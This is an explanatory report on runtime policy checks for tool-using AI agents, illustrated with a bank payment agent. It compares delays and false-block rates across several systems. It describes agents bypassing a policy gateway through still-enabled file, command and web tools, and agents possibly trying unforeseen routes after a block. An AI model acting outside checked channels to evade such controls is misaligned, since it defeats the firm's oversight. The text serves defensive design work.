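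Software can also reliably enforce a mistaken reading of the law. Joshi and colleagues' payments example involves the Currency Transaction Report, which US banks file for cash transactions above $10,000. Their sample policy requires the report for every payment with treasury approval, without checking whether the payment is in cash. The policy is only an illustration, but a bank that used it would file reports the law doesn't require. Lawyers should review coded rules against worked examples, including cases where the rule should not apply.

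### When the data behind a check is wrong

A check, like a reviewer model, will reach the wrong answer if the sanctions-list service gives it a wrong registration number. Similarly, the information barrier check would allow the email if nobody had marked the merger file as deal data.

Running a new rule over old logs will reveal some of these problems before they affect customers. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applied a deterministic check to 2,975 tool calls, once as if each call were about to happen and once after the run had finished, and the decisions were identical every time. The bank could therefore see which of last month's 600,000 alerts a new rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend having a new rule only flag actions at first, without blocking them.

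Neither method shows what the agent would do after a block. It might escalate properly, or it might try another route that nobody anticipated.

### Actions outside the checked channel

A check protects only the channel it is applied to. Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent systems whose built-in tools for files, commands and web access were still switched on. The model used those tools and never called the gateway.

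An agent that can write and run code is especially hard to contain because it may be able to contact other systems directly. Kaptein and colleagues therefore assume that the firm has built the agent's environment to intercept every action, which their framework cannot prove.

The safest design has the payment system refuse any release without a valid authorization, wherever the request comes from. The agent should hold no passwords or keys. Kodathala's gateway stores them and supplies them only after it has approved a call. A bank that rents a complete agent service with logs but no way to intercept actions can detect violations but not prevent them.

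### When several agents share a limit

Two agents can exceed a shared limit even when each one passes its own check. Suppose the bank allows $100,000 a day to one supplier and has already paid $60,000. Two copies of the payment agent each propose a $30,000 payment at the same moment. Each check shows $40,000 remaining, so both payments are allowed and the total reaches $120,000.

To prevent this, the software has to check the remaining amount and reserve it in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first request would then reserve $30,000, leaving only $10,000 when the software checks the second. If a payment fails, the software must return the reserved amount, or failed payments will use up the limit.

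The product that Kaptein and colleagues describe updates its shared state with a slight delay. They acknowledge that this delay may cause it to miss violations when many agents act at once, and that the most sensitive rules may need a stricter but slower method. Gong and colleagues did not test simultaneous requests.

### Added delay

Most measured checks take much less time than a model call, which can last several seconds. The table includes two systems for agents on a user's own computer. *AgentWall* (2026) checks commands and file access, and *CATP* (2026) also saves a record of each decision to disk before it continues.

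| System | Time or speed |
|---|---|
| Kodathala's gateway | At most 0.03 milliseconds added per decision |
| *AGENTCAP* | Under 0.2 milliseconds |
| *AgentWall* | 0.198 milliseconds on average |
| *Policy-Invisible Violations* | Under 1 millisecond |
| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | 1.1 to 2.8 milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions |
| Deontic rules, Joshi and colleagues | Under 10 milliseconds |
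| *CATP* | About 60 percent longer than without a policy; about 4.3 calls per second |

The figures come from different computers and cover different parts of the process, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. *CATP*'s result suggests that reliable record-keeping can take far longer than the decision. If the payment agent made four tool calls per alert, it would need about one check per second on average, which even *CATP* could handle outside the busiest periods. A firm that trades in microseconds could accept only the shortest of these delays, if any.

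The delay from these checks adds up in long tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that one session may involve dozens to hundreds of calls, which tempts firms to skip checks on minor actions or reuse earlier decisions. Both shortcuts can miss violations, because a minor action may make a later one noncompliant.

### False blocks

A check that blocks too much can stop useful work. When Wang and colleagues tested the household robot, their handwritten rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. On a set of banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven unauthorized calls, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

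General-purpose rules can do much worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a test in which generic monitoring rules caught about 70 percent of harmful runs but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless ones. At that rate, the bank's check would interrupt nearly 5,900 alerts a day.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) decided all 20 of its test scenarios correctly, including eight that involved several steps. Its developers note that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the result shows that the software follows its rules but not that the rules would cover a real deployment. *AgentWall* refused one command when it should have asked the user.

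The bank's reviewers have time for only about 80 more alerts a day, so in practice the check can falsely escalate at most 0.4 percent of all alerts. The bank can measure this rate by having an analyst investigate a random sample of the alerts the check stopped. It can then accept more false blocks on payments that would be hard to reverse.
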